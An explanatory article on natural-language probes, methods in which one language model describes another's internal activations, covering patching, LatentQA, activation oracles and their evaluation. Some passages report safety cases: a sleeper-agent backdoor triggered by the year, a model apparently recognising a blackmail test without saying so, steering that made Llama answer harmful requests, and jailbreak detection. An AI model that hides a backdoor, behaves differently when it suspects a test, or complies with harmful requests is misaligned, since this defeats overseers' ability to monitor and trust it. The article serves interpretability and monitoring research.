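# Language models as probes: describing in plain language what other models encode

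## What is a natural-language probe?

A natural-language probe is a language model that takes in the internal state of another language model and describes in ordinary sentences what that state contains. The model under study is the *target model*, and the model that writes the description is the *verbalizer*. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute internally, began building such probes for large language models around 2024. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic used one to audit a model before release. These probes descend from the classifier probe, a much smaller tool that answers one fixed question about a model's internals. The oldest problem with classifier probes also applies to natural-language probes,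 which is that a probe may have worked out a correct answer itself rather than read it from the target model.

### Layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between token positions, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that for every layer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out,

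vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token position. Most of the probes discussed here use activations from the residual stream.

An activation encodes more than the token at its position, because attention adds information from earlier positions. In "she tied the boat up at the bank", the vector at "bank" can encode that the bank belongs to a river. An activation can also encode things the text only implies, such as the user's likely occupation. But a person looking at the vector sees only a few thousand unlabelled numbers.

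### Classifier probes

The usual way to find out whether activations contain a given piece of information is to train a classifier on them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice back to 2015, when researchers tested word vectors for grammatical and semantic properties. The researcher picks a property, say the part of speech of each word, and runs the target model over texts that already have labels for it. The target model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher saves the activation h at each word and trains a small model to predict the label from h alone. The simplest version is linear:

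probabilities of the labels = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row of weights for each possible label. Multiplying it by h and adding the offsets b gives every label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training changes only W and b. The researcher then measures accuracy on activations that were not used in training.

High accuracy shows that the property is decodable. With the right weights one can recover it from the activation, and if the probe is linear, a weighted sum is enough. For some purposes nobody needs more than that. Barez and colleagues describe a test on a "sleeper agent", a model whose makers trained it to misbehave only when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in its prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a linear detector for it in 2024 out of pairs of prompts that had nothing to do with the trigger. In one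 pair the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to the question whether it is doing something dangerous. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and position along that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

High probe accuracy does not show that the target model uses the information. Belinkov cites experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's representations. Removing some properties that a probe could decode very well made little difference to the model's predictions. Another common test of use is *steering*, in which the researcher adds a vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the activations while the model runs. If the output shifts as predicted, that is evidence that the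 vector's direction influences behaviour and is not merely readable. Low accuracy does not show that a property is absent, since it may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to decode.

A classifier probe also requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for. They have to choose a property, find labelled data for it and train a probe on that data. As Belinkov notes, this ties the work to existing datasets and to properties that researchers already expect to matter. The probe's output is only a single number or one label from a fixed list. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) tried to identify which famous person or fictional character a model was impersonating on the instructions of a hidden prompt. They left linear probes out of the comparison because they would have needed to know the possible personas beforehand to train one.

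### When the probe does the work

Suppose a probe labels parts of speech almost perfectly. The activations may represent part of speech, or they may only identify the word, with the probe having memorised in training that "dog" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that when the activations preserve the full input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough examples.

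Their remedy was the control task. They took the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of annotated English, and gave every distinct word a tag drawn at random, which the word then kept wherever it occurred. "Dog" might become a preposition, always. A language model has no reason to represent these assignments, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. The measure that follows from this is

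selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Judged by accuracy on the real tags alone, the larger probe is better by 0.1 points, although it learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

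Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected this approach and argued that one should always use the most accurate probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. A weak probe underestimates this amount, and they see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since memorising is part of knowing a language. They also concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but not about the model. If a model gives every sentence a distinct set of activations, one can in principle recover the sentence from them, so the activations hold exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does. Models can still differ in how easy that information is to extract, but Pimentel and colleagues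 left a rigorous definition of ease of extraction to others.

This makes Hewitt and Liang's worry more serious for anyone who wants to learn about a model rather than its input. A strong enough probe can find in the activations whatever a careful reader could find in the text. The worry does not apply to information that is absent from the text. Activations can contain such information because they depend on the model's weights as well as its input. For example, they can reflect a secret that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) has put into the weights. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats such secrets as the only case where, under its definitions, a monitor with access to activations can outperform one that reads only the transcript.

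Researchers still use control tasks but have had to adapt them. Random tags suit properties of single words, and Belinkov thought it unclear how to extend the idea to whole sentences. One solution is to design the control around the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched (copied into another run). Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUROC margin of 0.284, and those on Qwen 2.5 7B had one of 0.263.

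### A language model as the probe

A pretrained language model is the extreme case of an expressive probe. A linear probe for 45 tags has tens of thousands of weights, while the verbalizer that Pan and colleagues used for their main results, a copy of Llama 3 8B, has about eight billion. It had also learned grammar, many facts and how conversations usually go before it received its first activation.

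In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) measured something close to this on a small scale. They trained a prefix, a string of artificial tokens placed before the sentence, that made GPT-2 itself name the part of speech, with no classifier attached. This version beat the linear probe on the real tags, 94.28% to 89.56%, but it also scored 74.48% on the control task, where the linear probe scored 48.75%. Its selectivity was 19.80, against 40.81 for the linear probe, and was the lowest of the three kinds of probe they tried.

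Yet when Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights to random values, the ranking on the real tags reversed. The prompted version fell to 13.14%, barely above always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.84%. Control scores also fell for every probe, which means that they depend on the activations as well as on the probe. Li and colleagues reasonably concluded that control tasks do not isolate what they are supposed to. Their other conclusion, that prompting adds little of its own, is harder to accept. In their set-up the probe and the model it reads are the same network, so randomising one randomises the other, and the prompted version's low score may only show that a randomised model does not work as a probe.

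The main concern with a verbalizer is more general than memorised labels. Liu (2026), writing about video models in *Probing the Latent World*, calls it the "attribution problem". A language model attached to another network can use its own knowledge of language to produce fluent and accurate descriptions, even when the network's representations hold little of what the descriptions mention. Verbalizers often start out as copies of the target model, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* observes that such a verbalizer also shares the target's priors. Its guesses will then tend to agree with the target's behaviour whether or not it has read anything from the target's representations.

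### From labels to sentences

Put formally, a natural-language probe is a function V that maps an activation h, and in some versions a question q, to a text:

V(h, q) = description

The question can be anything one can write down, such as "What is the assistant's persona?", and the answer can be as long as a paragraph. In most designs, the verbalizer receives an ordinary prompt with the activation h in place of a token's vector, then generates text as usual. Patchscopes and SelfIE do this with a model that has had no special training. LatentQA systems and activation oracles train the verbalizer on questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains the verbalizer to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

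This differs from asking the target model directly. Training shapes how the model answers, and its answer can omit what its activations contain. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulated safety test in which its model Claude had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Claude did not take it and wrote nothing to suggest that it had recognised a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The example does not establish whether that description was right.

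A natural-language probe also differs from a label for part of a model. A long-standing labelling method collects the texts that most strongly excite a neuron, and a person or a language model guesses what they have in common. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The features have no names, so someone still has to label each one from the texts that activate it. Such a label stays the same wherever the neuron or feature fires, whereas a natural-language probe describes one activation at one token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an NLA as replacing the learned dictionary with ordinary English.

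People build these probes hoping to catch things nobody thought to look for, and to get results that can be understood without a specialist, which Anthropic concedes its earlier tools did not offer. The main fear is that a language model writes equally good sentences whether or not the activation supports them. A classifier that finds nothing visibly fails by scoring near chance on its test data, but a verbalizer that finds nothing still produces a paragraph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a text about a historical dynasty, for which an NLA may name a particular king whom the text never mentions. Anyone can catch that error by rereading the text, but a false claim about a plan or a suspicion inside the target model can't be checked that way.

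## How can a language model read activations without being trained to?

A language model already reads activations when it generates text, since each layer works on the vectors from the layer below. In early 2024, two groups used this ability by copying an activation into a second prompt written to elicit a description of it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presented the technique as a general framework, and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) concurrently introduced a very similar method.

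### Patching an activation into a prompt

The procedure, known as patching, goes as follows.

1. Run the target model on a text.
2. Save the activation h at one layer and one token position.
3. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder token, such as "x".
4. Run the verbalizer on the second prompt up to a chosen layer, and there overwrite the placeholder's vector with f(h). If the verbalizer is the target model itself, f usually leaves h unchanged.
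5. Let the verbalizer compute its remaining layers and generate text as usual.

In one example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the chat model Vicuna 13B is both target and verbalizer. The saved activation comes from the last token of a text containing only the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". The second prompt lists names with short descriptions, starting with "Syria: Country in the Middle East", "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and a similar entry for Samsung, and ends with a bare "x". The pattern leads the model to describe x next, and since x now has the saved vector, the model describes whatever that vector represents.

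They repeated this for successive layers, patching each vector into the layer it came from. Vectors from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes Wales rather than Diana. The vector from layer 4 produced a description of a title held by queens, and the one from layer 5 a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales. The description first named Diana at layer 6, where it also gave her dates, her marriage and her humanitarian work. The second prompt mentions none of this, so the identification has to come from the vector. The model could have supplied the dates itself once the vector identified Diana, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information.

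### What the first experiments found

*Patchscopes* mainly compares patching with linear probes. The researchers took Wikipedia passages that mention some subject, saved the vector at the subject's last token and patched it into a prompt for one fact about that subject. The prompt for a country's largest city, for instance, is "The largest city in x". They tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on 1,453 data points covering 12 kinds of fact, and kept only facts that the model could already supply when prompted in ordinary text. Patching was significantly more accurate than the probe on six of the 12 kinds, including naming a company's chief executive (47.8% against 5.0%). It was significantly less accurate on one, naming the broader category of an object (54.8% against 65.6%).

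This was a hard test for the probes because half the tasks had fewer than 40 data points, and a probe cannot name a chief executive who never appeared in its training data. Patching also had many attempts at each item, while the probe had only one.

The same problem affects their experiment on two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. They used 46 questions for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. It answered 19.57% of them correctly when asked directly and 35.71% when told to think step by step, with a limit of 20 tokens. The researchers then moved the vector from the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" to the end of "The current CEO of", which raised accuracy to 50%. But they counted a question as solved if any pairing of source layer and target layer gave the right answer, which allows 1,600 attempts per question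 in a model with 40 layers. They rightly present the result as only a proof of concept.

Chen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-2-70B-Chat with a user's message made up of five placeholder tokens, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They patched the saved vector into all five placeholders at layer 3. In their main test, the vector represented one object in a short generated description of a text-based game world. The prompt asked the model to choose between two possible states of that object. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, with better results for vectors from later layers. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower end of that range isn't impressive. A linear probe needed about 100 labelled examples to do as well as the model.

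They also proposed a way to tell which words of a description depend on the vector. A model that has written "Mount Everest" may go on to "is a popular tourist attraction" simply because such sentences are common. For each word, they therefore compute

relevancy = P(word | earlier words, vector patched in) − P(word | earlier words, no vector)

A score near zero means the word would have been about as likely without the vector. A high score shows that the vector influenced the word, but the word can still be wrong, because a vector influences the output even when the model misreads it.

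### Same model, different model

A model's own activations are already in a form that its layers can use. If a vector goes back into the layer it came from, the layers above receive their usual kind of input, and only the surrounding text has changed. It is less obvious why layer 3 could use a vector from layer 40, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the layers may share one representation because each adds to the same running total. In their tests, patching worked best below layer 20. They think that at later layers too little of the network remains to carry the information from the placeholder to the position where the model writes its answer.

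Two separately trained models have no reason to share a representation. A direction that stands for royalty in one may stand for something unrelated in the other, and the vectors may not even be the same length. Vicuna 7B uses 4,096 numbers per vector and Vicuna 13B uses 5,120. The function f then has to translate between the two spaces, and the usual choice is an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset:

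f(h) = Ah + b

Researchers find A and b by running both models on the same texts, pairing each activation h from the target with the corresponding activation h′ from the verbalizer, and minimising the sum of ‖Ah + b − h′‖² over all pairs. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used cross-model patching to have Vicuna 13B describe names from Vicuna 7B's activations. Its descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than those Vicuna 7B gave from its own activations.

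Those two models belong to the same family. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tried an affine map across families, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and Ministral 8B as the verbalizer. Accuracy over six kinds of fact averaged about 8%. Llama reached only about 12% when reading its own activations under the same conditions, so we can't tell much from the experiment about how much the map itself loses. Similarity between the models may also matter, though the evidence comes from trained explainers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model explains another model's features better the more alike the two are.

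### Concepts injected into a model's own activations

With ordinary patching, nobody knows for certain what the vector contains, so it is hard to tell a false description from a surprising one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, avoids this problem by using a known concept. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activation on "Tell me about bread." and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model answered, he added the vector to its activations at a chosen strength. This is steering rather than patching because there is no placeholder to overwrite.

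An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way up the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect one, but some unreleased variants trained to avoid refusals often did. Lindsey also injected the vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The model did not say yes any more often, so a general push towards agreement does not explain the result.

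Detecting that a concept has been injected into a model's activations and naming that concept are different abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that adding a "bread" direction at a late layer will unsurprisingly make the model output "bread". To notice the injection, the model has to detect that its internal state does not fit the context. A natural-language probe depends on the model naming the concept, which large open models do less reliably than noticing the injection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B. Depending on the layer, the model reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

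Some of the detections are doubtful too. At one setting with strong detection, Qwen also answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that Qwen detects something, because it answered yes more often to the real question and never reported an injection in the 30 trials that had none. The guesses of "apple" suggest that a model can detect an unusual vector but make up its meaning.

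### Sensitivity to prompt, layer and scale

Small changes to the second prompt change what patching produces. *Self-explaining SAE features* applied the method to directions from a sparse autoencoder, using the question "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" One feature responds to words that begin with "Char". The model sometimes described it as a gift, presumably through an association with "charity", and such answers gave little indication of what the feature responds to. Asking the model to repeat "X" four times worked better. A commenter on the post noticed that some explanations were about letters of the alphabet, apparently because the placeholder was a letter, and got more consistent results with a shorter prompt and a more neutral token. The injection experiments also depend on wording. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness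 of the injected concept.

The results depend on both the layer the activations come from and the layer they are patched into. Activations from late layers have shifted towards predicting the next word, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues found facts about the subject harder to extract from them. When activations are patched into a late layer, the layers below still hold the original placeholder, "x", and the tokens that the model generates can attend to it there. When the researchers patched in vectors for "Paris Hilton", the descriptions changed from a hotel chain to the person by layer 6. From layer 7 on, Vicuna's output described x as a placeholder or a variable.

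The scale, or length, of the patched vector also matters. *Self-explaining SAE features* reports that explanations contradict one another when the scale is too low and become generic when it is too high, for example "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best scale differs from vector to vector. The paper generates 32 explanations per feature at scales from 0 to 200, then selects the best few using a score based on how the model behaves while generating them. The score helps, but it sometimes rates a wrong explanation highly.

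### The any-layer scoring rule

Published accuracies for patching often hide this sensitivity. Li and colleagues explain that the usual procedure patches the vector into each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counts a success if any of the outputs contains the answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so it gets 32 attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of producing the answer by luck, at least one would succeed 81% of the time (1 − 0.95³²). Outputs from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true inflation is smaller. It is probably worst on tasks with few plausible answers, such as naming an athlete's sport, where Llama got its best result under this rule (73%).

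Li and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 38% over six kinds of fact with the any-layer rule, and about 12% with a single output per item. The two figures also differ in their source layers, since the first averages over layers 1 to 15 and the second uses only layer 15. The any-layer rule tests whether some setting recovers the fact, which is of limited practical use because someone inspecting an unfamiliar activation gets 32 descriptions and no indication of which one to believe.

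### What has replaced untrained patching

Most later work trains some part of the process. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, kept the language model frozen and trained only the function f. Their simplest effective version is f(h) = αh + b, where α is a single scale and b is an offset vector, a total of 4,097 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. They tested it on vectors for Wikipedia topics, built much like Lindsey's concept vectors, and checked whether each description matched the right topic more closely than any other. Untrained SelfIE succeeded for 1.3% of topics, the simple version for 79.4%, and a version with a full matrix for 93.7%. These vectors isolate one topic each, so they are easier to describe than an activation from the middle of a conversation.

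In a related test on sparse autoencoder features, the offset b alone accounted for about 85% of the improvement. Because b is the same for every activation, it cannot contain information about any particular one. It may help partly by making the model's output match the style of the training labels. But the result also suggests that untrained patching often failed because the vector was in a form the model could not use, even though it contained the information.

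The other approach is to train the verbalizer, as Pan and colleagues did in LatentQA. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, such a verbalizer averaged 64% with one output per item, while untrained patching averaged 38% with 32 outputs per item. The trained verbalizer had the advantage of receiving activations from every token of the text rather than just one. However, Llama also scored 64% when it saw only the text and no activations.

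## How is a language model trained to answer questions about activations?

Supervised training needs activations paired with true statements about them, but nobody can write those statements by looking at the activations. Pan and colleagues solved this by choosing a property before collecting the activations. For instance, they instruct the target model to speak like a pirate and save activations from the conversation that follows. Because they know the instruction, they know the correct answer to a question about how the model will speak. They call the task LatentQA, for question answering about latents, another word for activations. Later systems have changed most of this method, but the answers they train on still come from text that the researchers can see.

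### From an instruction to a training example

Every LatentQA conversation begins with an instruction, called the control, that gives the target model a particular property. An ordinary user message, called the stimulus, follows. The control is needed because most messages alone only bring out the model's default style, which leaves little to ask about. For example, when the control is "Imagine you are a pirate" and the stimulus is "What color is the sky?", the target replies "It be blue, matey". The researchers save the target's activations at the stimulus tokens. The verbalizer receives these activations with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and learns to answer "Like a pirate".

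OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the data by listing several thousand controls, expanding each into a dialogue, and writing questions and answers about the dialogue. The answer to each question is either the control itself or something that follows from it, such as the pirate's goal (Pan and colleagues give "To sail the Seven Seas"). Of the 16,732 examples, 4,670 are about goals, 3,359 about personas, and 8,703 about information supplied in the prompt. The target did not always follow its instructions, so a stronger model wrote the replies for part of the data.

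What the verbalizer learns depends on which tokens the activations come from. At the tokens of the control, the residual stream still contains the embedding of the word "pirate", and a verbalizer that sees those activations can learn to copy the word. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore supply only activations from the stimulus, which can still reflect the control through attention. In early experiments without such precautions, the verbalizer often failed to generalise.

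### The loss, and how to steer with it

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. Activations from layer 15 of the target enter it at layer 0, ahead of the question. Pan and colleagues chose these layers after trying several combinations, and they suggest that middle layers hold the most meaning while entry at the bottom gives the verbalizer the most layers to work with. Training then minimises

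loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | activations, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer and the sum runs over all of them. This is the ordinary loss for a language model, except that part of the input consists of activations. Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the verbalizer's frozen weights.

One test used 25 scientists as hidden personas, none of whom appeared in the training data. The verbalizer saw only activations from the user's messages and had to name the assistant's most famous discovery. GPT-4 then picked the scientist based on that answer. Accuracy was 12% with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 88% with three billion and 92% with eight billion. The eight-billion version beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points, even though GPT-4 read the whole conversation. After a wrong guess, the procedure supplied another conversation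 as further evidence, so single-attempt accuracy was probably lower. The verbalizer and the target always grew together, so it is unclear which one's size caused the improvement.

The same loss can also steer the target. The researcher fixes a question and the answer they would like to be true, and computes how the activation h would have to change to make that answer more likely:

direction of change = gradient of log P(answer | h, question) with respect to h

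For example, a target steered with the question "What is the LLM's goal?" and the answer "Promote veganism" suggests a mushroom burger when asked for help with a dish. In practice, Pan and colleagues propagate the gradient past the activations and update the target's weights, so the method is a kind of fine-tuning in which the verbalizer provides the training signal.

They used it to make Llama 3 8B act as a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist. The model then gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests in their test and to 87% of 30 harmless ones, where the unmodified model had given none. A milder test used pairs of sentences that differ only in a stereotype. The share of pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability fell from 64.3% to 60.9%. DPO, a standard preference-training method, reached 61.7%, a difference within error.

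Pan and colleagues offer these results as evidence that the verbalizer does not merely hallucinate. The results partly support this, because the target's behaviour changed in the way the answer described even though the target never saw the answer. But they only show that the verbalizer matches certain descriptions to the right activations overall, and any particular answer can still be wrong.

### Activation oracles

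LatentQA covers three kinds of instruction, and its verbalizer always receives activations from the same layer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) aimed for a verbalizer that can answer any question about one or more activation vectors from various layers. They trained it on about a million examples.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or just after the activations |
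| Classification | 336,000 | A yes or no to a question about the text, such as whether its sentiment is positive |
| Instruction questions | 64,000 | Answers from the LatentQA data |

Context prediction is the largest part of the training because it works on any text without labels. The researchers take passages, half from web pages and half from chat conversations, and save the activations at one or more neighbouring tokens in each. The oracle must then predict the tokens before or after them. The limit is 20 tokens in the paper's main text and 50 in its appendix. The predicted tokens never overlap with those that supplied the activations, so the oracle has to use information in the activations about the surrounding text.

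This task directly rewards recovering nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that oracles trained this way can answer questions by paraphrasing the text they have recovered, a shortcut known as text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues knew of this risk, and they give the oracle a single activation in two thirds of their classification examples because it could answer many of those questions through text inversion if it had the whole sequence.

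A prompt to the oracle names the source layer, then has one placeholder for each activation, then the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?". The question marks after the layer number are the placeholders. LatentQA replaces the placeholder's vector outright. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the size of the oracle's activations grew twentyfold during training with injection at layer 0 and 100,000-fold with injection at layer 1. They therefore keep the placeholder's vector h and add the activation v to it at the same length:

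h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so v contributes only its direction. The scale therefore no longer has to be tuned for each source of activations, a persistent difficulty with untrained patching. They inject at layer 1 because layer 0 gave results 1% to 11% lower on three tests with Llama 3.3 70B. For their two smaller open models, the training loss was the same at either layer.

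Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. The oracle for Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU, and the one for Llama 3.3 70B took about 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200.

### Does varied training data help?

Karvonen and colleagues compared the untrained model with oracles trained on the instruction questions alone, on those questions plus classification, and on the full mix. They tested several models on tasks unlike the training data, such as extracting a secret word from a model trained to hide it. The full mix gave the best result in ten of the 12 combinations of model and test, and was within error of the best in the other two.

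Adding tasks to the training mix also adds examples, so the researchers ran a second comparison on Qwen3-8B with the total fixed at 400,000. One oracle was trained only on instruction questions and classification. The other was trained on 60% context prediction and so had fewer examples of the first two tasks, yet it did better on most measures. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still. The fixed-size comparison is good evidence that variety helps independently of quantity, though it covers only one model and one added task.

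The benefit of varied training also depends on the model. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did about equally well with every training mix on a test of facts learned in fine-tuning, but it differed from the other oracles in several ways, including full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. For Gemma 2 9B, variety mainly made training less sensitive to the learning rate. An oracle trained only on instruction questions scored 91% on one test with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best, while the full mix gave stable results across nearly all rates. Adding another task, explaining sparse autoencoder features, brought mixed results, and it was left out.

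### Later changes to the recipe

The instruction questions have a weakness that adding other kinds of data does not fix. In one LatentQA example, printed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the control asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer is that it presents such paradoxes, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that data like this teaches oracles to be vague, because the activations often do not contain the answer in any accessible form and training therefore rewards guessing. The questions also concern the prompt rather than the model's own reasoning.

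They made four changes to the recipe for Qwen3-8B and measured each on AObench, a test suite they built, where chance performance scores zero. The original recipe scored 0.244.

The first change replaced the LatentQA questions with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude reads a chain of thought written by the target, splits it in two and writes a question about the second part. It is told to ask about something that is hard to infer from the text of the first part but that the activations there could plausibly reveal. This change raised the score to 0.310, the largest single gain.

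The second change was to use on-policy text, which is text the target itself generated, for context prediction. Predicting the target's own next words should require knowing what the target is about to do, whereas predicting how a web page continues mostly requires knowing the page. The argument is plausible, but this change alone only raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274. Its effect within the full recipe is harder to isolate because the new questions also come from on-policy text.

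The third was the choice of layers. The original oracle trained on activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way up the target model. Using layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, about 62% of the way up, gave a score 0.025 higher than using layer 18, and supplying layers 21 to 25 together raised the score by about 0.05.

The last change doubled the strength of the injection:

h′ = h + 2‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

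This had little effect on the overall score, but the part that measures how well the model avoids hallucination rose from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues suspect that language models normally spread their attention fairly evenly over tokens, so a single token that carries all the information has to stand out.

Together the changes nearly doubled the score, to 0.435, and improved results on most of the individual tests. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the capability gains "marginal" and see the main benefit in answers that are more specific and follow instructions better. In line with this assessment, when they trained oracles on narrow tasks to see how far the approach could go, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly exceeded them. They also tried adding reinforcement learning and DPO, but in both cases the language model acting as judge could not reliably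 distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Others have used the same training method on newer models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) trained an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, in which three quarters of the layers that mix information between tokens do not use standard attention. The LoRA adapter had to cover those layers too, and the code that collected activations had to be corrected because it was off by one position. After these changes, training took about 36 hours on one B200 processor and reached a validation loss comparable to the older oracle's.

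*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) differs more, using a design it credits to Choi and colleagues. It feeds activations from every layer of the target into the corresponding layer of the oracle, which avoids the layer mismatch that LatentQA training had to overcome. In the training data, 37.5% of examples concern what the target assumes about the user, 37.5% are context prediction on web text, and the rest require the oracle to give the target's replies or next reasoning step.

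### Answers that go through a list of concepts

An activation oracle gives no indication of what in the activation led to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to fix this by placing a narrow channel between the activations and the verbalizer. An encoder first reduces each activation h to a few active concepts, and the verbalizer sees only those:

h′ = E · TopK(Wh + b)

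W has 32,768 rows, one per concept, and Wh + b measures how strongly the activation expresses each one. TopK keeps the 16 largest values and sets the others to zero. The matrix E converts the result back into a vector, which enters the verbalizer at layer 0. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

Huang and colleagues train the encoder and verbalizer together on unlabeled web text. Each example is a 48-token passage split into three equal parts. The target processes the first two parts, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle part into concepts, and the verbalizer predicts the last part from those concepts. They then freeze the encoder and train the verbalizer on questions about what the target infers about its user, such as marital status. A separate automated procedure labels each concept based on the texts that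 activate it most.

Concepts can fall out of use during this training. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of them stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. When the researchers added a second loss that pushes unused concepts towards current activations, over 90% stayed in use.

After training on at least 36 million tokens, the system did as well as a LatentQA verbalizer on questions about the user's age and gender, which had been held out of training. A version with a fixed sparse autoencoder as its encoder did poorly, so the encoder has to be trained together with the verbalizer. In another test, the system had to recognise a dangerous request disguised by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. For one type of jailbreak, it succeeded 50% of the time, while every other method succeeded less than 30% of the time. However, the channel loses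 information. For another type of jailbreak, removing the channel at test time more than tripled the system's success rate.

With the channel removed, the system is an ordinary LatentQA verbalizer, but it still did substantially better on the jailbreaks than one trained on the same data without the channel. Training through the concepts therefore seems to teach the verbalizer something that remains useful without them.

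It is less clear how well the concepts explain an answer. When Llama 3.1 8B refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the verbalizer mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent evidence because the labels and the answers come from different procedures. But the same label also includes full stops and references to future events, so judging this evidence would require knowing how often the concept is active on harmless requests.

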